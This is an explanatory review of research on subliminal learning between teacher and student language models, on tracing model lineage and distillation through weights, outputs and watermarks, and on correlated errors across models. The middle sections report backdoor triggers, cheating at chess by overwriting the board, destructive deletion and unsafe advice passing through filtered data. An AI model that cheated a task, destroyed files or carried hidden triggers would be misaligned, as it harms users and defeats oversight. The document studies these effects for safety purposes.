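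This explains how numbers can carry a liking for cats. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats, and it also has arbitrary side effects on which numbers the teacher writes. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the side effects. The easiest way for the student to reproduce them is to acquire the vector, and the liking comes with it. In a different base model, the same liking would have different side effects, so training that model on these numbers would not pass on the liking. This is also consistent with divergence tokens, since a small push would change the teacher's choice only where two tokens were nearly tied.

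Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the whole effect depends on a shortcut in training. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a correction, so that the new weights are

W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are thin tables of numbers. (A scaling factor is left out here.) Their shared dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means learning 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that preferences passed best at middling ranks and not at all when they trained every weight.

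Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion came from the setup. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, but low ranks need larger steps. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the preference most strongly. On about 26,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student named cats 87 percent of the time at rank 1 and 3 percent when all its weights were trained. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer without LoRA in a small Pythia model. LoRA therefore makes the effect much easier to produce but isn't necessary for it.

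The steering vector explanation has better support, though only for simple preferences. Blank and colleagues found that a preference passed to students mainly when adding the vector directly could also produce it. The vector had no effect for four animals, and no student acquired a preference for any of them. In Pythia, however, Tang and colleagues found that this relation disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

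Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) tested the vector explanation on a skill. They taught a teacher model to imitate a small random network that turns four whole numbers into four others, an arbitrary task that the student could not have seen before. After the student trained on the teacher's unrelated word lists and answers, its answers on the task accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for the best straight-line formula. A steering vector optimised for the task did as well as the student, at 39 percent. But when the researchers moved every input halfway to the next whole number, the vector's score fell to 11 percent and the student's only to 29. The student had learned something that one vector, added at one layer, could not reproduce.

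### Skills, triggers and cheating

Dubiński and colleagues also tested letter counting and cheating at chess. In their chess environment, the model faces an engine too strong to beat, so it can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board position. The table shows their results alongside the two cases of unsafe behaviour.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Before training | Control student | Student |
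|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | Answers to unrelated questions | 27% | 27% | 44% |
| Cheats at chess | Number lists | 11% | 7% or less | 58% |
| Destroys files or accounts | Plans for safe tasks | 6% | 11% | 34% |
| Gives unsafe laboratory advice | Advice that a filter judged safe | 20% | 18% | 49% |

The third row counts the episodes in which an agent had the chance to investigate first and still irreversibly destroyed something. When Dang and colleagues looked only at each agent's first action, a control student with a harmless teacher also became more destructive, rising from 1 to 16 percent, because its training had taught it to act at once. Without the controls, this effect would have looked like a trait passed on by the teacher. The biased students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete anything.

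A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher the harmless rule of answering in French whenever a question mentioned a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French 23.5 percent of the time when a question mentioned a woman's name, and never when it mentioned a man's. Dang and colleagues tried to pass on a backdoor for deletion, and their students did not acquire it at all, though their teacher may have learned the rule too weakly.

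In several of these experiments, the students learned from both the teacher's text and the probability it gave to each likely next token. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes these probabilities as a richer channel for hidden traits. With text alone, the student learned nothing about the random network except the format of the answers. The French rule passed through text alone, but this took 50 times as much data. The letter-counting students trained only on text. Web pages don't contain these probabilities, so the results that relied on them are most relevant to a company that distils its own models.

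Students don't always pick up exactly the trait their teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, cities and animals, then measured how much the student's preference for each possible answer rose. In 75 percent of 900 cases, some other answer rose more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald raised "green" more than "emerald". Amjith and colleagues gave teachers a hatred of cats. The students of these teachers named the cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model. They had picked up the topic but not the attitude. But students of teachers that hated crimson rarely called it their favourite colour, so the attitude sometimes passes on too.

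Small changes in the setup can hide the effect or remove it. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student gave wolves as its answer 50 percent of the time when its input began with the standard instruction it had seen in training, and 13 percent of the time without it. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", their own name, when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers. Three of Dang and colleagues' students, trained the same way from different random starts, chose a destructive first action 9, 38 and 60 percent of the time. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that a more complex bias, the opinion that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer at all.

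### Students from another family

Cloud and colleagues found that lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to copies of itself but not to Qwen2.5. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same with letter counting. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5 percent after training on a Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3 percent after training on a control teacher's, but 81 percent after training directly on letter counting.

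Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's traits can sometimes cross the barrier. They trained thousands of small student models under many settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
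| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits do transfer between unrelated models, but usually very weakly. Many of the strongest cases in Pythia came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability to predict text. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include the teacher's probability for the word "bear" itself. In one pair that Tang and colleagues checked, almost nothing transferred once they removed animal names from what the student copied.

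Dang and colleagues report that a Llama teacher's habit of deletion passed to a Qwen student, which chose a destructive first action 25.5 percent of the time, up from 16.2 percent. This is weak evidence because data from a harmless teacher had raised the same measure by 15 percentage points in Llama students, and one of the three Qwen students became less destructive after training.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the barrier by treating the teacher as a random network that scrambles its traits into numbers, which only a student with nearly the same network can unscramble. This fits the failed transfers between model families and the finding that shuffling destroys the signal, but fits less well with the finding that Pythia students still learned from random draws.

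### Judging the teacher and student together

A single list of numbers has the same effect on a student whoever wrote it. The source matters because it indicates what thousands of other lists from the same teacher have in common. The same list may therefore pass an item-by-item check in two datasets even though only one of the datasets is safe. For this kind of data, it is sound to reject everything from an untrustworthy source, as a hadith critic did in refusing even the harmless reports of a known liar.

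Reliability on the task isn't enough to judge a teacher by, so a developer who wants maths solutions also has reason to check how the teacher behaves when it advises people or deletes files. This matters more when teacher and student are related, because closeness between models helps the student pick up all the teacher's traits, good or bad. Hadith critics, by contrast, trusted a man more for having been close to his teacher, as Layth's secretary was. Dang and colleagues trained one teacher to prefer reversible actions, and its students chose them in 83 percent of the cases where deletion was the right answer, compared with 1 percent for the original model. Their filter did not remove reversible actions from the data, so the students may simply have imitated what they saw there.

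It can be hard to tell from models' names whether they share starting weights. Preferences passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think this is likely because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. OpenAI's list of the models that wrote synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether any of them share starting weights with it. Published records can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues wanted to compare Pythia models that, according to their release, had started from different random weights. They found that the models had all started from the same weights, so they had to train new ones for the comparison.

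Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety tests need to look deeper than a model's behaviour. One option is to use the transfer of traits to study the teacher. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained students on replies from a teacher with a hidden quirk, then questioned the students about themselves. One teacher became peppier as a conversation went on. The training data contained only single replies, so it could not show the escalation, yet the students described it in detail. The single replies were already fairly peppy, which may have given the students a hint.

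## Can a model's teacher be identified from the model itself?

The published record of a model's origins can be missing or wrong, so researchers have looked for evidence in the model itself. A model can descend from another through its weights, when a developer fine-tunes an existing model or merges several, for example by averaging their weights. It can also descend through data, when it trains on another model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B descends in both ways, because DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a small Qwen model from Alibaba on text that R1 had written. Its weights should therefore point to Qwen and its way of reasoning to R1.

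What a tester can find out depends on their access to the model. Open models come with their weights, but a commercial service usually returns only text, sometimes with token probabilities.

| Test | Needed from the model under test | Needed from the possible parent or teacher | Descent it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between outputs | Text | Text | Either kind, without telling them apart |
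| Distance between weights | Weights | Weights | Through weights |
| Effect of each fine-tuning task | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Through weights, with its direction |
| Growing preference for a teacher's text | Token probabilities, also from an earlier version | Text | Through data |
| Watermark | Text | The secret key and text marked with it | Through data |

### Measuring how far apart two models are

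PhyloLM, which Nicolas Yax and colleagues published in 2025, gives models the same short prompts and compares how they continue them. It uses Nei's genetic distance, which biologists developed for comparing populations:

D = −ln( Σ pᵢqᵢ / √(Σ pᵢ² × Σ qᵢ²) )

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of continuations in which the two models choose token i. If one model continues with "the" 75 percent of the time and "a" 25 percent, and the other does the reverse, the fraction is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51. Two models with identical habits have a distance of 0.

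Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, object that PhyloLM compares only the first few characters when models divide text into tokens differently. They compared the meaning of whole answers instead. They gave 305 models the same 600 prompts and used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They then compressed the lists and measured the distances between models. A classifier trained on these distances told documented relatives from random pairs about 92 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for one that used PhyloLM and 59 percent for guessing that models from the same organisation are related. This is a fairly easy test, because most random pairs come from obviously separate families.

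Similar outputs don't show whether a model inherited another's weights or imitated its text. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compared the weights instead. Subtracting one model's weights from another's doesn't work if the models have different sizes or store the same internal units in a different order. Ritch therefore described each layer by how it links tokens to other tokens, kept only the tokens that all the models had, and measured the angle between two models' sets of layers. The angle is 0 for copies and close to 1.57 radians (a right angle) for models trained independently. The table gives the median angles.

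| Relationship | Spanner | PhyloLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Merged model and each parent | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Model before and after long further pretraining | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| The student's base and the same teacher | 1.57 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated models from one developer | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated models from different developers | 1.57 | 1.16 |

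The weight distance does not detect distillation at all, as Ritch intended. PhyloLM doesn't detect it reliably either, since the students were no closer to their teachers than the students' base models were. That comparison covers only seven students, and the distances varied widely. PhyloLM also makes unrelated models from the same developer look related.

Training can also erase the evidence of a model's descent from its weights. Ritch followed two training runs of a Pythia model that began with identical weights and used nearly the same text. The distance between their weights grew from 0 to 1.46 after 4,000 steps and 1.55 by the end, almost as large as the distance between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues found that preferences can still pass between such models, so a large distance doesn't rule out subliminal learning.

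In a set of 117 models with documented origins, Ritch tried to distinguish 83 parent-child pairs from pairs of unrelated models by different developers. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of the unrelated pairs, Spanner detected 82 of the 83 and PhyloLM about 55. The pair Spanner missed involved Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by cutting down a larger model and then distilling it.

Ritch also checked 101 parents that developers had listed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two of the models showed no relation to their listed parents. For eight others, developers had listed the chat version of a Qwen model as the parent, but the weights were almost identical to those of the base version. Ritch does not call these listings wrong. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights each would cost about $30 in computing, so a much larger check is affordable.

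### From distances to a tree

Neighbour joining, another method from biology, turns a table of distances into a family tree. It can't simply join the closest models first, because some change much faster than others. Suppose A and B come from one version of a model and C and D from a slightly later version, and the developers trained B and D for much longer. The distances are

AB = 5, AC = 3, AD = 6, BC = 6, BD = 9, CD = 5

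A and C are the closest pair only because neither has moved far. Neighbour joining allows for this by taking into account how far each model is from all the others. With n models, it joins the pair with the lowest value of

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) d(i, j) − Σₖ d(i, k) − Σₖ d(j, k)

This value is −24 for the pairs (A, B) and (C, D) and −22 for every other pair, so the method finds the true families. It then treats the joined pair as one point and repeats the calculation.

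The distances also show whether a tree fits the data. Four models can be divided into two pairs in three ways. Here the distances within the pairs add up to 10 for AB and CD and to 12 for each of the other two divisions. On a perfect tree, the two largest totals are equal. A measure called δ divides the gap between these two totals by the gap between the largest and smallest, so 0 means a perfect tree and values near 1 mean a poor fit.

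For Ritch's weight distances, δ averaged 0.03 within documented lineages and 0.27 across them. For PhyloLM, the averages were 0.27 and 0.36. Nearly all the weight distances across lineages are close to the maximum, so small random differences probably determine how the tree groups the families, and its deepest branches mean little. Neighbour joining recovered 35 of 49 documented families exactly from the weights and 20 from PhyloLM, so a tree of weights works well for tracing fine-tuned models.

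### Which model came first

A tree built from these distances, like a stemma built from counts of differences, doesn't show where its root belongs. Wu and colleagues put the root halfway along the tree's longest path. The rooted tree roughly follows the models' release order, but this method assumes that all families change at the same speed, and Qwen and Gemma models appear from the tree to have changed faster than Llama models.

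Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, recovered the direction from the effects of fine-tuning. Training on a task raises the probability a model gives to the examples it trained on, and its descendants tend to inherit the increase. For each pair of models, the researchers measured the change in average log-probability on every task. If the first model is the parent of the second, one task should rise and the others should stay about the same. They scored each possible parent by

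s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δ_min is the lowest. (These δs are unrelated to the measure of how well a tree fits.)

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths, raising its maths score by 0.5, then fine-tunes the result on translation, raising its translation score by 0.3. The maths model's score as a parent of the translation model is 0.3. The base model's is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, because two task scores have risen. If the translation model is treated as the parent of the maths model instead, the translation score falls and the parent score is −0.3. A program then chooses the tree with the highest total, which here runs from base to maths to translation.

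The researchers tested the new method on 25 trees of seven or nine models that they had trained themselves. It found the right parent 74 percent of the time with the actual training examples and 56 percent with fresh examples of the same kind, compared with 12 to 17 percent for guessing. A simpler method based on similar outputs got 62 and 51 percent. In these tests, the researchers had to specify the root model for both methods and every training task for the new one. The new method also assumes that no model is missing from the tree, an assumption that will frequently fail because developers often don't release their intermediate models.

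### Looking for a teacher

A model doesn't need to share any weights with its teacher, so finding the teacher requires other evidence. The obvious test is to ask which candidate's text the student finds most predictable, but some text is easy for every model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore compared the student with an earlier version of itself. They collected answers from every candidate teacher to the same prompts and scored each candidate by

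score = average of (ℓ_earlier − ℓ_later)

where ℓ is the average of −log p over an answer's tokens, so a lower ℓ means more predictable text. Suppose teacher A's answers have an ℓ of 0.52 in the earlier version and 0.50 in the later one, and teacher B's go from 1.10 to 0.80. The student still finds A's text easier, but it has moved much further towards B, which is the likelier teacher.

In controlled tests with four candidates, this method identified the right teacher for all 19 students, while predictability alone did so for 2. It also picked R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from it. In another test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. But the method failed for all the public models when it used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. This is a serious limit because many commercial models hide their reasoning.

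Identifying the teacher is easier when the tester knows it is among the candidates. To decide whether any candidate was the teacher, Rawat and colleagues required the top one to beat the runner-up by a set margin on two collections of prompts. When they set the margin using other students of the same teacher, they detected 13 of the 19 students and named no model wrongly after removing the true teacher from the list. When they set it without any students of that teacher, as an investigator looking into a new model would often have to, they wrongly named another model in 5 of the 19 cases.

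A student's weights can also help identify its teacher. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used an image model's weights to generate pictures that the model classified with confidence, then compared its answers on those pictures with each candidate teacher's. With 100 pictures, they identified the right teacher 87 to 89 percent of the time from four candidates on one dataset, and 75 to 79 percent of the time from three candidates on another. The method became unreliable when imitating the teacher made up less than half of the training objective. A student could then appear more similar to an unrelated model with the same architecture than to its teacher.

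Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, reversed the comparison for models that handle both images and text, testing whether the suspected teacher predicts the student's answers better than other models do. They also warn that fingerprints designed for text models can mistake one multimodal model for another just because both contain the same language model.

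### Quirks that are unlikely to arise twice

Correct answers shared by two models are poor evidence that one learned from the other, because each model can reach them independently. Correct readings shared by two manuscripts are poor evidence of copying for the same reason. A shared quirk is good evidence only if it is arbitrary and the student model couldn't easily have picked it up from public text.

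Huang and colleagues mention a dispute over whether the image-and-text model Llama-3-V was a copy of MiniCPM-V. Part of the evidence was such a quirk. Both models could read characters on ancient Chinese bamboo slips, and they misread some of them in the same way. MiniCPM-V's developers had labelled the images themselves and had not released them, so coincidence and shared web data were both poor explanations for the similarity.

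OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, and Rawat and colleagues tested whether this quirk could help identify models trained on o1's text. They showed each model o1's answers both with the original characters and with codes in their place, then measured how much training had increased the model's preference for the originals. The increase was 0.057 to 0.073 for four models that they had trained on o1's text. For nine models that they didn't expect to have learned from o1, it was at most 0.007, except for Google's Gemma-3-12b-it, which reached 0.037. The researchers treat the quirk as a clue, not as sufficient evidence by itself.

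A model's name for itself is weaker evidence. Soon after DeepSeek released V3, users noticed that it sometimes said it was ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, but V3 could also have learned the name from the many ChatGPT conversations that people had already posted online. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's web data included answers from OpenAI's models. The name shows that a model was trained on such text, but not who collected it or why. A correct name proves just as little, since developers routinely train their models to give it.

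An earlier version of the model would also help. If that version didn't use the wrong name, and the developer added no new web text before the later version, the name more likely came from the fine-tuning data. Even then, the developer might have used a public collection of ChatGPT's answers without querying ChatGPT.

### Watermarks that survive in a student

A watermark is a quirk that a developer adds on purpose, so it is possible to calculate how likely another model is to have it by chance. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into green and red halves, and the teacher chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. The split changes as the preceding tokens change, so a reader sees nothing unusual. A student trained on enough of this text also starts to choose green tokens more often.

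Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tested for this by giving the student n different contexts and measuring the share g of green tokens it would write next. If the student has never learned from text marked with that key, g should be close to one half. The chance of a share this high or higher is then at most

p = exp(−2n(g − ½)²)

With 5,000 contexts, a share of 53 percent gives p = 0.0001, which is strong evidence, while a share of 51 percent gives p = 0.37, which is no evidence. Favouring green tokens more strongly makes detection easier but the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduced this trade-off by favouring green tokens mainly where a stand-in for the student already gave them a high probability. At the same accuracy on school maths problems, their method lowered p from 0.09 to 0.01.

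Some newer watermarks leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged and use the key only to make the random choice between tokens. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) detect these in *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, with a method that resembles subliminal learning. They calculate the direction in which a small model's weights would move if it trained on the suspect model's text, then do the same for the teacher's text marked with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the directions that unmarked models have in common, they compare the suspect's direction with each key's. If the real key's is the closest, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

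At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, this test detected 79 percent of 1,200 student models trained on watermarked text when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45 percent when it depended on three. An earlier method detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had also failed to learn the maths they were trained on. None of the 50 students trained only on unmarked text tested positive.

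A positive result establishes that the suspect learned from text written under that key, but not how the developer got the text. The developer could have queried the teacher or downloaded a dataset that somebody else had made. Marked text could also reach a model through ordinary web pages, though it's unclear whether they contain enough of it. A negative result covers only the subject tested. When Chang and colleagues used ordinary chat prompts to test students distilled for maths, they detected almost none of the students.

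Even a 0.1 percent error rate is too high for an indiscriminate search. Ritch counted about 442,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in November 2026. Testing them all at that rate would falsely implicate about 440, possibly more than the number of real students. The test is much more convincing when investigators already have a reason to suspect a particular model.

### More than one parent

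Merged models, like contaminated manuscripts, fit poorly into a tree. When Ritch averaged the base and chat versions of a Qwen model, the result was equally far from both, at about 0.14. Ogawa and colleagues exclude merged models. On Ritch's weight distances, a program that draws networks recovered 40 of the 49 families, slightly more than neighbour joining.

The test by Rawat and colleagues requires one candidate teacher to stand out, so it could report no distillation if two teachers had contributed equally. EngGPT2, which had a mixture of teachers, might pass as independent for this reason. Including a model closely related to the true teacher among the candidates could have the same effect. The researchers also don't know which model their test would identify if one teacher wrote the data and another rewrote it.

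Teachers may also have learned from each other. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the best matches were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS on text from those models, or all three may have learned from o1. Because o1 hides its reasoning, it scores badly in the test even if it was the real teacher. Editors comparing manuscripts can infer a lost copy, but this test can choose only among models whose text the tester has. The researchers also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS and used the much older GPT-2 XL instead, so they call the result highly uncertain.

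The evidence about Alibaba's QwQ-32B is better. Its preview version came out in November 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and the final version in March. Between the preview and the final version, QwQ-32B moved clearly further towards R1 than towards any other candidate. The dates are consistent with this result, but R1's text could also have reached Alibaba through public datasets.

### The accusations of 2026

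In early 2026, the largest American developers complained publicly that others were distilling their models. According to a Reuters report cited by Rawat and colleagues, OpenAI wrote a memo accusing DeepSeek of training on the outputs of American models. In an NBC News report they also cite, Google described an attempt to clone its Gemini model with more than 100,000 prompts. Anthropic alleged that other developers had distilled Claude through its commercial service.

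The companies' detection systems rely mainly on records of requests, such as IP addresses and account details. These records can show that someone was collecting answers on a large scale. Even 100,000 answers would be a substantial training set, about an eighth the size of the one DeepSeek used for its small models. But the records don't show that a particular model was trained on the answers, and outsiders can't check them. Tests on the finished model may show what it learned from, but not who collected the text.

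DeepSeek's account of V3's web data offers an innocent explanation for a resemblance to OpenAI's models, but it covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show what the company used in later stages of training.

Rawat and colleagues also tested R1, using an older DeepSeek model for comparison. The closest matches included o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, and the preference for o1's unusual characters was 0.94. This fits OpenAI's complaint, but 0.94 is more than ten times the figure for students that the researchers had deliberately trained on o1. The gap may partly reflect how badly the older model handled such characters. The researchers describe the result as preliminary, and one of them works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study.

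A watermark could provide better evidence in future disputes. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, too late to help with the complaints it made at the start of that year.

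## When several models agree, how much does that prove?

Someone who can't find out where a model's answers came from can put the same question to several models and see whether they agree. Suppose three witnesses each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If one witness's mistakes have nothing to do with another's, all three are right 51.2 percent of the time and all three are wrong 0.8 percent of the time. The probability that a unanimous answer is right is therefore

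0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.985

If two of the witnesses copied the third, there is really only one witness, and the probability stays at 0.8.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the witnesses' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Averaging the judgements of n equally accurate witnesses is as informative as averaging those of

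n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten witnesses with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, here about 1.7.

The formula applies to averages, and a unanimous answer can be worth even less. Suppose ten witnesses repeat the same source on 60 percent of questions and answer independently on the rest. If the source is also right 80 percent of the time, the witnesses' correlation is 0.6, but their unanimous answers are right only 81 percent of the time. Ten independent witnesses rarely all agree, so nearly all the unanimous answers come from questions where they repeated the source.

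### Too many people to conspire

Muslim theorists had a name for a report that reaches people from so many others that they could not have made it up together. They called it mutawatir, which literally means "recurrent". Weiss (2018), in *Knowledge of the Past*, explains the theory of al-Ghazali, a theologian and jurist who died in 1111. Al-Ghazali set four conditions:

- The people making the report must know it to be true and not just believe it.
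- Their knowledge must come from the senses.
- There must be too many of them to have invented it together.
- All of this must hold at every stage of transmission.

The last condition is very demanding. A hadith that hundreds of people passed on in the ninth century fails it if all their chains run through one common link. Al-Ghazali's examples of mutawatir knowledge included the existence of Mecca and the number of daily prayers. According to *Notes on the Term Mutawātir and Its Reception in Hadīth Criticism* (2009), theologians and jurists used such reports to establish the truth of prophecy, and hadith scholars did not compile them because everyone already accepted them. From the fifteenth century onwards, some hadith experts tried to apply the category to ordinary hadith, which caused confusion. QuranTalk Blog's *The Myth of Mutawatir Hadith* (2024), a polemic against the category, cites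 Brown as reporting that the thirteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Salah thought at most one hadith met the standard.

Some theorists put the minimum number of people at forty or seventy. Al-Ghazali thought only God knew it, and compared looking for it to looking for the moment when childhood ends. He also saw that many people can be wrong without conspiring, because a few can invent a story that the rest repeat in good faith. His example was the Shiite belief that the Prophet had appointed Ali as the first imam, which he, as a Sunni, thought was false. Too many people held it for all of them to have conspired.

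Al-Ghazali dealt with this by requiring the original report to be true. Weiss objects that this makes the theory useless for settling a dispute, since the two sides disagree about whether the report is true. The requirement that there be many reporters at every stage is more useful, because it makes people ask whether there were many at the start.

A modern scoring method has the same problem. *Mathematical Hadith Verification With Information Theory* treats separate chains as independent, so if each has probability p of being wrong, the probability that all n are wrong is about pⁿ. The method allows for bottlenecks where chains pass through one person, but it relies on the names in the chains. It would therefore overrate the forged notebook about reason, for which several people had invented separate chains.

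### Juries and followers

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If n voters (an odd number) each have probability p of being right and vote independently, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of eleven 75 percent and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority gets worse as the group grows.

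The theorem fails if the voters share a source. In the example where witnesses repeat one source on 60 percent of questions, the majority would be right only 88 percent of the time, even with an unlimited number of witnesses.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether someone who can't judge a subject should side with the larger group of experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, yet their agreement adds nothing. To see why, let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two people's belief in it. The weight of their agreement is

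P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The bracket that begins with P(X | H) measures how strongly X's opinion alone supports H, and the other bracket measures what Y adds. If Y always agrees with X, Y's bracket is 1/1, which adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by agreeing with X 40 percent of the time whether or not X is right, because the bracket is then 0.4/0.4. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. This could happen because Y ran a separate experiment or looked for flaws in X's reasons. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

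David Coady disputed this in *When experts disagree* (2006). As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady argued that people who repeat a weather forecast may be bad forecasters but good judges of forecasters, so if sensible people all rely on the same forecaster, that is a reason to trust the forecast more.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) answers a similar argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. If a student checks that a classmate is good at logic before copying her answer, the check is evidence that the classmate is reliable. But once we know about the check, it makes no difference to our evidence whether the student then copies the answer or misses the exam. The same reply works against Coady. If many developers distil DeepSeek-R1, this suggests that they found it good, but a particular answer doesn't become more likely to be right each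 time another student model repeats it.

A copied answer still adds some evidence if the copier checks it. Suppose the classmate is right 80 percent of the time, and the student who copies her catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. They then agree on a right answer 80 percent of the time and on a wrong one 10 percent of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 89 percent of the time. An equally accurate student working independently would have raised the figure to 94 percent.

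Barnett also shows that people can lack independence without copying anyone. Millions of people might separately discover the same way of telling a chicken's sex from its strut, which works 90 percent of the time. If they all apply it correctly, their unanimous verdict is only 90 percent reliable, because anyone who knew one answer could predict the rest. Two models that never learned from each other can likewise make the same mistake because they were trained on the same web pages, and a family tree of models would not reveal that shared source.

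### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

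The researchers then estimated how this agreement changed with what two models had in common. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| What the two models have in common | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not measured |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Choosing models from different companies therefore helps less than one might expect, particularly if they are all good. Some similarities are hard to explain from public information. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

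The 60 percent figure can't be used as ρ in the formula for the effective number of witnesses, because it describes only which wrong option the models chose when both were wrong, while ρ also depends on how often they are wrong together. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a person's. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that value, averaging the ratings of all 20 models is about as reliable as averaging those of 1.5 independent ones. This may be too pessimistic, because an odd rating from the person would make all the models seem to err in the same direction.

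The comparison with random guessing also exaggerates how much of the similarity comes from the models themselves. Some wrong options are so tempting that unrelated people would choose them too. Better models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their remaining errors may be on questions with an especially tempting wrong option. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, since good models would then agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

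Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for tempting options by using the other models' wrong answers to the same question as the baseline. They wanted to predict shared mistakes without looking at any test results. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts about 50 times each, then compared the answers by compressing them, as in the program that did poorly on the Finnish manuscripts. The distance between two answers x and y is

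(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length and xy is the two answers joined together. If the answers take up 400 and 500 bytes separately and 750 together, the distance is 350/500, or 0.7. The researchers then removed the part of the distance that they could also predict from answers with their characters shuffled. What remained depended on the order and structure of the text.

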